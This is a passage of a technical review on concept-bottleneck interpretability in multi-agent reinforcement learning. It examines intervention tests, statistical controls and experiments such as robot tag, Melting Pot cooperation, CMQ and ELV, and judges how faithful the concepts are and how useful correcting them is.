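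Grupen chose replacement values more carefully. In a cooking game, reward fell when the researchers overwrote one agent's estimate of which way its teammate was facing. They repeated the test with the estimate the agent produced most often in normal play, and with unfamiliar estimates pointing in other directions. Reward fell in every case, so it is less likely that the policy simply broke down because the input was unfamiliar. That remains possible, because a familiar direction can still be unfamiliar in combination with the teammate's position.

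Another approach is to train the network on the kind of intervention the test will use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training covered interventions of that kind. For car A, developers could overwrite concepts at random during training so that f learns to handle unusual combinations. That would change the policy, and the results would hold only for the retrained car.

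### Random concepts as a control

A test score means little unless one knows what score a meaningless explanation would get. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) used this idea to check the tests themselves. They studied explanations added to image classifiers after training. Each explanation lists concepts and their importance, and a scoring method uses the list to make a prediction, which is then compared with the classifier's own.

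One test starts with a perfect explanation, which consists of the weights in the classifier's last layer. It then randomises the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A sound method for scoring explanations should give a worse score at each step, but two earlier methods failed. One of them, which trains an additional network with a million parameters to interpret the concepts, reproduced the classifier's top answer 9 per cent of the time with the perfect explanation and 98 per cent of the time when both the importances and the concepts were random. A network of that size can apparently recover the answer from almost any set of numbers. The other method gave a score of 100 per cent before and after the importances were randomised, because it never used them.

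Kumar and Ahuja's own method passed, but counting only matching answers can miss a large error. With random importances, the predicted top answer still matched the classifier's 97.5 per cent of the time, even though the error across all the class probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.86. A fidelity score for a merging car could miss a similar change if it recorded only the chosen action and ignored how close the car came to choosing another.

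In a concept layer, f is a trained network and can learn to use arbitrary numbers. A suitable control would be a second policy trained the same way but with scrambled concept labels. Its flip rate might well be as high as the real policy's, in which case a high flip rate shows only that f uses its inputs. The direction test should distinguish the two policies. The Sokoban researchers ran a similar control, adding random signals of similar size to the real ones. The random signals produced the long route in 33.7 per cent of cases on average, with wide variation, compared with 94.6 per cent for the real signals. The gap was much smaller for the box interventions at the same layer, with 31.5 per cent for random signals and 56.2 per cent for real ones.

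### Can a reader predict the next action?

A good explanation should help someone predict what a policy will do. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark called CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It uses three policies for the survival game Crafter, trained with different rewards so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and writes five predictions, each naming a change to the game state and the action the policy should then take. The researchers make each change and run the policy. The score is the share of predictions that come true.

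Explanations from the paper's own method, which tests each claim on the policy before including it, scored 0.46 for faithfulness. The best alternative scored 0.20, and rewriting the explanations without testing them gave 0.18. Fluency did not indicate faithfulness, since nearly all the explanations written by language models scored above 0.95 for fluency, including those from a model that never examined the policy and scored 0.14 for faithfulness.

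The benchmark's designers acknowledge its limits. No human readers took part, and an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broader strategy. Prior knowledge can also inflate the score. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, a language model with no access to the classifier's workings scored 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from the data and retrained the classifier, the score fell to 0.54, because the language model had been relying on prior knowledge about reoffending. A safety driver who predicts that car A will go when B slows down may likewise be using ordinary knowledge of traffic. A fair test would compare predictions made with and without the concept display.

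Prediction also fails to distinguish policy X from policy Y. If a tester edits the scene so that B slows down, Y's estimate of "B will yield" rises and Y accelerates, although Y computes the estimate and the acceleration separately. A reader who predicted the acceleration from the estimate would be right. That may be good enough for a driver who only wants a forecast, at least in familiar traffic, but not for an engineer who wants to correct the car by changing the estimate.

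### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers who study communication between learned agents have faced the same difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what another agent does. Positive signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore every message (*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, 2020).

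Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent could send a message before both chose an action. The payoffs changed at random every round. They measured signalling with a quantity called speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Speaker consistency is zero if an agent's message gives no information about its action. In games with two actions per player it was about 0.20, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. However, it was still about 0.20 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it reached the receiver, throughout training. When they altered messages directly, the receiver's choice barely changed in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of games with eight actions.

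This happened because the network produced messages and actions from the same internal layers, which had already sorted situations by the action the agent was about to take. Any output attached to those layers would reflect that sorting, and even a message output with no training of its own scored 0.17. The score fell to 0.03 when messages and actions came from separate networks.

Similarly, in a concept layer with a residual, the concept estimates are like messages from the early part of the network, and f is the listener. Accuracy measures something like signalling, and the flip rate measures listening. An estimate can correlate closely with the car's next action even when f takes most of its information from the residual, because the estimate and the action both depend on the same internal features.

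Averaging can also hide an agent's response to messages. Lowe and colleagues describe a case in which one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which vary between games, so over many games each message precedes each reply equally often, and a measure that ignores the payoffs shows no effect. Similarly, car A might respond to "B will yield" by accelerating near the end of the ramp but holding its speed earlier on. The engineer should compare actions within the same scene before averaging.

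In a team, overwriting car A's estimate of a concept may change what A does without changing what car B does next. Researchers therefore have to record the other agents' actions too if they want to learn whether a concept matters for coordination.

### How much can 10 or 20 episodes show?

*Escaping Local Views* reports 10 episodes for each overwritten value, and Zabounidis and colleagues ran 20 for each policy on real robots. The usual margin of error breaks down with so few, since it gives a margin of zero for 10 wins out of 10. The Wilson interval is a better choice. For a win rate p from n episodes, its 95 per cent limits are

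[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Wins | Win rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |

A fall from 10 wins to none is clearly real. *Escaping Local Views* reports a fall from 10 to 7 for one overwritten value, which is not convincing because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five if the overwrite had no effect. With 20 episodes, a rise from 5 wins to 19 is also clearly real, but a rise from 5 to 7 could easily be due to chance.

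These intervals cover only the variation between episodes played by one trained policy. Results may vary more when the policy is trained again. In the simulated game with two robots a side, Zabounidis and colleagues twice trained their policy with a residual, and its win rate averaged 51 per cent with a standard deviation of 35 points, a spread that running more episodes would not reduce.

### How small errors add up

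The earlier calculation for whole agents extends to single concepts. If each of n agents has k concepts, each wrong 1 per cent of the time and again independently, the chance of at least one error in the team at a given moment is

1 − 0.99ⁿᵏ

The strict-bottleneck robots in the tag game produced 26 outputs per team of two, 54 per team of three and 140 per team of five. If each output is treated as a separate concept, the chance of an error is 23 per cent for a team of two, 42 per cent for a team of three and 76 per cent for a team of five.

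Real errors are not independent. Three of each robot's outputs together describe the attackers' strategy, so they tend to be wrong together, and robots that run the same policy may all misread the same confusing scene. With this correlation, errors occur at fewer moments, but more of them occur at once, which could be worse for the team.

An error also matters only if it changes an action. If all 140 outputs had policy X's flip rate of 90 per cent, the chance that an error changes at least one action would be 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)¹⁴⁰, or about 72 per cent at each moment. With policy Y's flip rate of 2 per cent, it would be about 3 per cent, so a policy that depends more on its concepts needs those concepts to be more accurate.

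## What did experiments with expert-labelled concepts find?

Researchers first built concept layers into multi-agent policies in two projects. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2022 workshop paper by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, described agents for video games, and Grupen extended the work in a 2023 thesis. Zabounidis and colleagues published a study of a robot game of tag the same year. In both projects, people chose the concepts beforehand, and a program supplied the correct values during training. These studies are now old and used small networks, and much of the later work on labelled concepts has used single agents.

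### Training a concept policy model

Zabounidis and colleagues call their design a concept policy model. All the robots on a team run copies of one network, which works in four steps:

1. Early layers process the robot's observation, and a recurrent layer adds what the network has kept from earlier moments.
2. The concept layer turns the result into concept estimates.
3. In some versions, a residual carries other numbers past the concepts.
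4. The last layers choose an action from the concepts and the residual.

Training adjusts the whole network at once to maximise

(reward term) − 10 × (sum of the errors on all the concepts)

The reward term grows when the network gives more probability to actions that turned out better than expected. For a concept that is a quantity, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. For a category, Zabounidis and colleagues use focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network still gets wrong and so helps it learn rare values.

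A hard model has no residual, so it is a strict bottleneck. A soft model's residual is larger than its concept layer, with 23 residual numbers to 9 concept outputs for two robots a side, and 78 to 18 for five. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that a larger residual makes the concepts less informative about the decision and corrections less effective, but they left a full test for later work.

A soft model needs some safeguard, because the residual could carry the concepts' information a second time. The last layers could then use the copy, and correcting the concept would change nothing. The safeguard here is whitening, which transforms the outputs so that no two of them are correlated. If x is the list of outputs for one example and μ the list of their averages, the whitened outputs are

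x′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ)

where D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix.

Whitening removes only linear correlation. Suppose a concept c is −1 when an opponent is to the left, 0 when it is straight ahead and 1 when it is to the right, each equally often, and suppose the residual carries c². The covariance of the two is the average of c³, which is zero, so whitening has nothing to remove. But the residual still shows whether the opponent is straight ahead. A policy that depends only on that fact could get it from the residual, and correcting c would then have no effect. Some linear correlation may also remain in practice, because the method approximates whitening in repeated steps. Zabounidis and colleagues ran only two steps because more made training unstable.

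Whitening can also remove too much. It pushes the concepts to be uncorrelated with one another, even though a robot within tagging range must also be close. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to this and instead penalise the mutual information between the concepts and the residual. Mutual information is zero only if the two are statistically independent. In the example above it is 0.92 bits, so this penalty would detect the problem that whitening misses. However, an extra network has to estimate the mutual information, and Oguntola and colleagues had not yet compared the two methods thoroughly. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) is entirely about separating concepts from residuals.

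### Tag in simulation

In the tag game, attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. A robot can tag an opponent that is close enough and in front of it, which takes the opponent out of play. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed one of three scripts (sweep left, sweep right or move at random).

The defenders had up to five concepts. "Range" is whether an opponent is close enough to tag, "Strategy" is the attackers' script, "Target" is the attacker to pursue, and "Orientation" and "Position" are the angle and distance to each opponent. The hard model learned all five, but the soft model learned only Range, Strategy and Target.

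The table shows the defenders' win rates in per cent. Zabounidis and colleagues trained each simulated policy twice and tested each version over 100 episodes. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the two versions. The real robots played 20 episodes per policy. "Corrected" means an algorithm, not a person, replaced every wrong concept estimate with the true value at every time step.

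| Game | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 v 2, simulated | 83 ± 1 | 84 ± 1 | 51 ± 35 | 55 ± 9 | 19 ± 7 |
| 3 v 3, simulated | 74 ± 1 | 80 ± 1 | 55 ± 31 | 57 ± 27 | 16 ± 6 |
| 5 v 5, simulated | 78 ± 4 | 86 ± 1 | 32 ± 1 | 40 ± 1 | 31 ± 4 |
| 2 v 2, real robots | 25 | 95 | 10 | 0 | 35 |

In simulation, the hard model won more often than the others at every team size, and the differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that a concept layer need not reduce performance. But the policy without concepts also had no expert labels, so it had to learn from reward alone what the hard model learned from an expert. The soft model did very well in some training runs and badly in others, and in teams of five it failed to learn at all. None of the gains from correction in simulation was statistically significant. This is unsurprising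 for the hard model, because its estimates were already mostly right.

In further simulated runs, a hard model with only Orientation and Position won 80 per cent of its two-a-side games and 72 per cent of its three-a-side games, nearly as many as with all five concepts. With only Range, Strategy and Target, it won 23 and 27 per cent. The soft model with the same three concepts plus a residual won about twice as often, so the residual presumably carried some of the missing information about orientation and position.

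A human supervisor would want to know something like "the attackers are sweeping left", but the defenders could win nearly as often without the Strategy concept. This is a problem for the argument that people understand a team through its high-level concepts. However, when Zabounidis and colleagues forced Strategy to "left" or "right" in the three-a-side game, the defenders moved towards that side, so an operator could still use the concept to steer the team.

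### Correcting the real robots

The real version used four small wheeled robots on a square about 1.8 metres wide. A motion-capture system measured their positions and directions and supplied these to the policies as observations. The policies received no training outside the simulator, and the real robots moved and turned differently from the simulated ones.

The hard model's Target estimates were wrong 92 per cent of the time, although there were only two attackers to choose between. Its typical error on Orientation rose from about 18 degrees to about 107, roughly as bad as random guessing. Correcting every estimate raised the robots' wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games.

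That result shows that the fault lay in the stage that turned observations into concepts, because the later stages had learned a way of playing that still worked on real robots. An engineer would find it much harder to learn this from a network without a concept layer. But the corrections that mattered most were to distances and angles, which a program can calculate from the positions the robots already received. Once an engineer knew where the fault was, the sensible repair would be to add that calculation to the policy. The trial therefore supports using concept layers for debugging more than it supports having a human supervisor correct robots while they move.

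The soft model could not benefit in the same way because it had no Orientation or Position concept to correct. On the real robots, its Target estimates were right 87 per cent of the time and its Range estimates 97 per cent, yet it won only 2 games in 20. After correction it won none. This suggests that correcting the labelled part of this policy gave little help, but it isn't evidence that correction did harm, since a gap of that size would arise by chance about half the time. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the shift to real robots had also corrupted the residual.

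The policy without concepts won 7 games, more than either uncorrected concept model, though again the differences could be chance. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever the attackers did, so changes in its observations would probably have done little harm to its performance.

A human supervisor would probably correct some concepts and miss others, so the trials with partial corrections are closer to real use. These are the hard model's results on the real robots:

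| Concepts corrected | Games won out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 4 |
| Orientation and Position | 16 |
| All except Strategy | 12 |
| All five | 19 |

Correcting Range, Strategy and Target did slightly worse than correcting nothing. Correcting Range and Target as well as geometry seems to have lowered the number of wins from 16 to 12. In simulation, two of the three partial corrections also gave win rates slightly below the 83 per cent achieved without correction. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that correcting Range and Target made the robots' estimates of Strategy worse. This could happen because corrected robots behave differently, which changes the observations used for the next estimate.

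Most of these drops are too small to trust. A gap as large as the one between 16 and 12 would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The gap between 12 and 19 is more convincing, and it means that leaving one concept uncorrected can remove much of the benefit of correcting the other four. A supervisor of merging cars may therefore correct one value and see no improvement until someone also changes another.

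### Using concepts to study a team

Grupen used interventions for a different purpose, which was to find out how agents had learned to work together. Each agent has its own strict bottleneck, called a concept bottleneck policy, and minimises a joint loss:

L = L(reward) + λ × L(concepts)

The experiments used games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments for research. Each agent saw a small window of squares around itself and estimated the positions and directions of the other agents, along with the state of objects such as cooking pots. The number λ sets how much errors in these concept estimates count. For λ up to 0.5, the agents earned as much reward as ordinary ones. Above 0.75 their performance fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in all but the easiest setting, because learning the labels overwhelmed learning the task.

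In the cooking game, two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it for a shared reward. The reward doesn't show whether they cooperate. In one kitchen, each side has a full set of ingredients and tools, so the agents can do well by splitting the work or by ignoring each other. To test for cooperation, Grupen overwrote everything an agent estimated about its teammate. Reward collapsed in a trained pair where one agent fetched tomatoes while the other handled dishes, but hardly changed in a pair where each agent cooked on its own side.

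The same test showed how much cooperation each kitchen required. Overwriting the teammate concepts brought reward close to zero in every trained pair when a counter divided the kitchen and the agents had to pass items across it. Reward fell less when passing items was helpful but optional.

Grupen next overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time. Of everything an agent estimated about its partner, only the direction the partner was facing mattered. The earlier check with familiar and unfamiliar directions gave the same result. This is plausible because an agent's direction is a fair guide to what it will do next. For example, an agent that picks tomatoes from the bottom counter and carries them to a pot on the right spends most of its time facing one or the other.

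Grupen then trained new agents without the direction concept, and they came to depend instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen concludes that learned teams rely on narrow conventions, which would help explain why they often fail with unfamiliar partners. The result also implies that the signal a team uses depends partly on which signals the designers chose to label, so a concept's importance in one policy is weak evidence of its importance in another, even for the same task.

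To find agents that leave the work to others, Grupen overwrote an agent's estimates about itself, such as its own position. Reward fell sharply when both agents were working, but did not change when the overwritten agent was one that never moved. Reward fell slightly when a productive agent and an unproductive one shared the same space. Grupen treats the size of the fall as a measure of how lazy an agent is, but the slight fall may instead have occurred because the disrupted agent got in its partner's way.

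Making an agent stand still and checking whether the team's reward changes is a simpler test that would also find an idle agent, and it works for any policy. Concepts add more for finding out which information an agent uses, because without them an engineer has no obvious way to remove "which way my teammate is facing" and leave everything else unchanged.

### Roles, free-riding and a misleading correlation

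In capture the flag, two red agents played two blue ones, and Grupen repeated the interventions at intervals during training. At the 45th checkpoint the red team was losing, and by the 55th it had found a winning strategy. One red agent then did worse only when Grupen overwrote its estimates of itself, the attacking blue agent and its own flag. The other did worse when Grupen overwrote its estimates of every agent and both flags. Grupen inferred that the first was a defender and the second an attacker, and recordings of the game matched this. An observer could have reached the same conclusion by watching, but the interventions could run automatically throughout training.

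Clean Up is a mixed-motive game. Agents earn reward by eating fruit, but the fruit grows only if somebody cleans a polluted river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. Under interventions, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, which could easily have been read as cooperation.

Grupen looked for a better explanation by comparing the outcomes of all the interventions. Let xᵢ be the list of rewards that the agents receive under intervention i. The method tries to reconstruct each xᵢ from the others by choosing weights βⱼ that minimise

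‖xᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ‖² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. The interventions whose weights remain nonzero have similar effects, and Grupen draws a link between them.

A strong link joined two of agent 1's own estimates, the location of the nearest pollution and the direction that agent 4 was facing. No link connected agents 1 and 2. Agent 4 cleaned the river, and agent 1 apparently waited for it to go there before eating the fruit that appeared where agent 4 had been. When Grupen disrupted either estimate, agent 1 lost its way and collided with agent 2, which is why the two agents' rewards fell together.

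This interpretation is plausible, and the same link appeared when Grupen described the outcomes by idle time or by the distance between agents. But it is based on one trained group, and a link means only that two interventions had similar results. The version based on rewards describes each intervention with only one number per agent, so with many interventions to choose from, several combinations may fit about equally well.

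The case also shows a weakness in the cooking test. Overwriting an agent's beliefs about its neighbours can lower a team's reward even when the agents aren't cooperating, because they bump into each other. If merging cars earned less reward after an engineer scrambled car A's estimate of car B, that would not show that the cars had learned to cooperate, because A needs the estimate even if it is only avoiding B.

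Grupen checked whether the concept values carried extra information by replacing all of them with the true values in Clean Up. Reward fell very slightly, which suggests that the concept values carried only a little. Grupen does not report the same check for the cooking game, where the surprising dependence on a single concept appeared.

### Faults that people fixed before the agent ran

Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent is a single-agent case, but it shows a more practical way for people to use concepts. The agent has successive concept bottlenecks, first for objects and then for the relations between them. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations, and a program converts the network into a decision tree. The tree revealed that the agent was using a shortcut, following its opponent's paddle.

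The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable signal. The researchers fixed the agent by removing the opponent from its inputs.

They made a similar repair in *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stayed there and scored well without ever finishing the level. The researchers added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, which the agent already computed as a concept. The new agents completed the level every time.

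In these experiments, people made one change and then had time to test the result, whereas a supervisor correcting "B will yield" during a merge would have only a few seconds. The Atari agents normally received exact object positions from the game. When Delfosse and colleagues added position errors and made the detector miss 5 per cent of objects, agents with a neural network as the last stage still learned well in every game except *Kangaroo*.

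There are still few studies of people correcting concepts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a doctoral thesis, calls human-focused studies of concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning the most pressing need in this line of work. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and Marconato (2026) let people change a model's concepts in two studies with 705 participants. This improved accuracy only under certain conditions, including that the task seemed difficult and the concepts were easy to identify. These were classification tasks, though, so participants did not have to correct a moving agent.

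### Beliefs about other agents

Because car B's choice depends on what it expects car A to do, a useful concept for A might be B's own estimate of the situation. Oguntola and colleagues built this into a team. Each agent has labelled concepts that represent its beliefs about the world, and it also predicts the beliefs of every other agent. The accuracy of those predictions counts towards its reward:

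reward = task reward − λ × (average error in predicting the others' beliefs)

Only training requires access to the other agents' beliefs, so a trained agent's partners can be people or other software.

The test was a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which was secretly the target. A team of "good" agents tried to get close to the target without giving it away, while an adversary tried to identify it from their movements. Without a belief layer, the good agents averaged a reward of 1.89. Belief labels alone raised this to 2.21, and the extra reward for predicting others raised it to 2.76. When the adversary received the extra reward instead, its result improved from about −15.2 to −14.0.

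These results, which Oguntola and colleagues call preliminary, are averages over five training runs in one simple game, using the best settings they found. They show that modelling beliefs can improve play. Nobody overwrote a belief to see whether the agent's action changed, so the results do not show that the stated beliefs explain the actions.

In this design, the part of the network that estimates an agent's own beliefs learns only from the labels, not from reward, so a policy cannot gain reward by distorting those estimates. But the extra reward might encourage aggressive driving. An agent can earn it by understanding others better or by making them easier to predict, and a car that cuts in sharply makes it easier to predict that the driver behind will expect a collision.

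*ToMCAT* (2025) continued this line of research with a network that learns to infer teammates' goals and beliefs from their past and present behaviour, without information about their rewards or policies. That fits traffic better, since car A will rarely have information about car B's software.

### Which concepts are worth having?

In all the multi-agent experiments above, people chose the concepts by judgement. Raman and colleagues asked how to choose them by calculation, so far only for single agents. Their rule is that a concept is worth having if the agent would otherwise confuse situations that call for different actions.

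They illustrate this with four states in a ring. At each step, an agent receives a reward of 1 in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. It can stay or move one place either way. Suppose it may know only one fact about its state, either whether the number is even or whether it is a multiple of 3. The figures below are total rewards from each starting state, calculated with γ = 0.9.

| Starting state | Best possible | Knows "even" | Knows "multiple of 3" |
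|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

An agent given the concept "even" can follow the best possible policy, which is to stay on odd numbers and move off even ones. An agent given only "multiple of 3" cannot tell states 1, 2 and 4 apart. Its best plan is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, so it leaves state 1 even though staying there would have earned the same reward. The two concepts are equally easy for a person to understand, but only "even" is useful for the decision.

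The example also shows how loose the bound 2ε/(1 − γ)² can be. The second agent confuses states 1 and 2, where staying put is worth 10 and 8.1, so ε is 1.9. The bound on the loss is therefore 380, but the actual loss is at most 0.9, and no policy in this game can earn more than 10 in total.

With γ = 0.99, a common choice for longer tasks, the limit becomes 20,000 times ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most 100 in total, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.005. It is informative when the concepts separate nearly everything that matters, as "even" does, but otherwise it is far too loose to serve as a safety guarantee.

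The selection method is more useful than the bound. It starts with a trained policy and estimates the value of each action in many states. It then searches a list of candidate concepts for the small set that best separates states with different action values. When the concepts were perfectly accurate, the method beat simpler selection rules in four of five tasks, by 5 per cent in the game *Boxing* and by 159 per cent in balancing a pole on a cart. The chosen concepts also made simulated corrections more effective. After a program corrected a random half of them, reward was 87 per cent higher than with the next best selection in a small grid world, but only 0.5 per cent higher in *Boxing*.

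This method could easily miss the Pong problem, because the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle separate the states about equally well. Someone still has to know that the opponent might later behave differently. In a team, the value of A's actions also depends on B's policy, so a concept that made no difference with the old version of B's software might be essential with the new one.

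### The price of labels

Without a simulator to supply labels, people need a lot of time to produce them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) applied the training method from the tag game to five single-agent tasks, where it used between 1 million and 15 million labelled situations. At five seconds each, a person would need nearly 1,400 hours to label a million.

Their own method needed at most 500 labels in three simple tasks, 3,000 in *Boxing* and 5,000 in Pong, with almost no loss of reward. It alternates between two stages. In one, the concept layer learns from a small batch of labelled situations that the current policy has met. In the other, the concept layer stays fixed while the rest of the network learns from reward. To decide what to label next, the method trains several concept networks and picks the situations on which they disagree most. If three out of five networks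 predict "yes" and two predict "no", the disagreement is

1 − 3/5 = 0.4

Ye and colleagues also replaced the human labeller with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can interpret images. Agents trained on its labels reached 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum reward in two grid worlds but less than 25 per cent in the other three tasks. Pong was hard partly because a single image does not show how fast the ball is moving. Labelling "B will yield" presents the same difficulty, since the labeller needs to see how B's speed changes. Much stronger models now exist, so these figures probably understate what automatic labelling could achieve today.

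Cheaper labels do not help with concepts that nobody has thought of. *Escaping Local Views*, from September 2026, uses no labels. Its agents learn their own concepts during training, and the researchers work out afterwards what each one appears to represent.

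## What did experiments with concepts the agents learned for themselves find?

Two methods from research led at Nanjing University let the agents learn their own concepts: CMQ, from *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and ELV, from *Escaping Local Views*.

Both papers test their methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each soldier in one army is a separate learning agent, and the game's built-in program controls the other army. Both papers also use Level-Based Foraging, in which agents on a grid often have to work together to collect food.

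### Concepts in the mixing network

CMQ puts its concepts in the mixing network, which the agents need only during training. CMQ calculates the team's value in five steps:

1. Each agent estimates the value of its own possible actions from what it has observed.
2. The mixing network receives the full state of the battle, including things that no single agent can see. For each of 16 concepts it computes two lists of numbers, or embeddings, one for "present" and one for "absent".
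3. A small scoring function turns the two embeddings into an activation probability p, the estimated chance that the concept is present.
4. The network computes two weighted sums of the agents' values, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to p.
5. It adds up the blended values of all the concepts, each multiplied by a weight called a credit, to get the team value.

In symbols, with αₖ as the credit of concept k and s as the full state,

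Q(team) = Σₖ αₖ [ pₖ Qₖ(present) + (1 − pₖ) Qₖ(absent) ] + f(s)

The paper describes its concepts as supervised, but its training loss contains only the error in the team value. Later it describes the structure of the concepts as learned "without supervision". It does not name any of the 16 concepts.

In the paper's hypothetical example of an intervention, the network gives a concept a probability of 0.1, but a human expert knows the concept is present. The expert overwrites 0.1 with 1, which changes the blend from one-tenth "present" and nine-tenths "absent" to "present" alone. This corrects the information that goes into the team value. The paper proposes this as a way to find and adjust failures of cooperation after training.

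To see what such a correction can do, suppose two agents can each attack or retreat. Agent 1 values attacking at 5 and retreating at 3, while agent 2 values attacking at 2 and retreating at 4. There is one concept, with a credit of 1. Its "present" sum is 3 × Q(1) + Q(2), and its "absent" sum is Q(1) + Q(2). The blend is 1.2 × Q(1) + Q(2) when p is 0.1, and 3 × Q(1) + Q(2) when p is 1.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team value, p = 0.1 | Team value, p = 1 |
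|---|---|---|---|
| attacks | attacks | 8 | 17 |
| attacks | retreats | 10 | 19 |
| retreats | attacks | 5.6 | 11 |
| retreats | retreats | 7.6 | 13 |

The overwrite changes every team value, but the best pair of actions is the same in both columns, as it always is when the mixing network's weights are positive. The paper requires the credits to be positive, but the weights inside the two sums must be positive too.

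Even with negative weights, the overwrite would not change what the agents do. Each agent picks an action from its own value estimates, which are computed in the first step, before the concepts come in. CMQ's concepts therefore have a flip rate of zero in use. In the merging example, an engineer could set a CMQ concept to any value without changing whether car A brakes or accelerates.

The concepts also could not normally be read while the agents are acting, because they are computed from the full state. A SMAC agent acts only on its own partial observations, which cover a fixed range around it and exclude global information (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A developer could calculate the concepts only afterwards, from a complete recording of the battle.

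The concepts do affect training, because the weight on an agent's value determines how strongly an error in the team value adjusts that agent's network. In the example, the overwrite raises agent 1's weight from 1.2 to 3, so the same error would adjust its network 2.5 times as much. A developer who suspected that one agent was getting too little credit could intervene on the concepts and train again. CMQ also overwrites concepts at random during training to prepare the network for interventions. This requires each concept's true value, and the paper identifies no source for it.

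### How well CMQ played, and what its concepts meant

*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares CMQ with eight other methods, training each one five times. On an easy StarCraft map, all the methods did about equally well. On the hardest maps, CMQ's average win rate was nearly 20 per cent better than that of the best existing methods, although on one of these maps it did not beat all of them. It also scored higher than the other methods in a foraging task with three agents and three pieces of food. The paper shows 75 per cent confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95 per cent ones and so make the methods look more clearly separated.

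The lead on the hardest maps may be partly due to how the rival methods were set up. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *SMACv2* that existing methods, including the standard mixing-network method QMIX, performed strongly on all the original StarCraft maps. A large gain over QMIX three years later suggests that the comparison used a weaker version of QMIX or trained it less.

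There is much less evidence that people can interpret CMQ's concepts. It comes from one map, where each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. For one episode, the paper plots the agents' contributions under one randomly chosen concept. Agent 5 contributed a lot while it was under attack, and its contribution turned strongly negative when its health reached zero at step 10. Agent 4 was far from the enemy and contributed little at first.

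This pattern in the agents' contributions is sensible, but it doesn't establish what the concept represents. "Agent 5 is under attack", "the fight has started" and "fewer than ten steps have passed" are all consistent with it. Choosing between them would take more episodes, including some in which agent 5 survived.

The other evidence is a set of cluster plots. The researchers took the embeddings of three random concepts over 30 episodes and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together in two dimensions. The points formed clear groups according to whether the concept was active. The design makes such groups likely whatever the concepts represent, because each point represents a blend of a "present" and an "absent" embedding. If p is usually close to 0 or 1, most points will lie near one of those two embeddings. The researchers also interpret clusters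 within the groups as separate modes of cooperation, but the plots don't show what the clusters mean, and nobody checked them against the agents' behaviour.

### Concepts inside each agent

ELV moves the concepts to a place where they can affect actions. They sit inside each agent's own value function, between its observations and its value estimates, and they remain there after training. At each time step the calculation runs as follows:

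1. A recurrent layer combines the agent's observation with its last action and what it has kept from earlier steps. The result is a list of 64 numbers.
2. The network turns this list into 16 concept slots. As in CMQ, each slot has a "present" and an "absent" embedding and a probability p that blends them. Each embedding has 16 numbers.
3. An encoder takes the slots of all the agents and compresses them into a shared context of 32 numbers.
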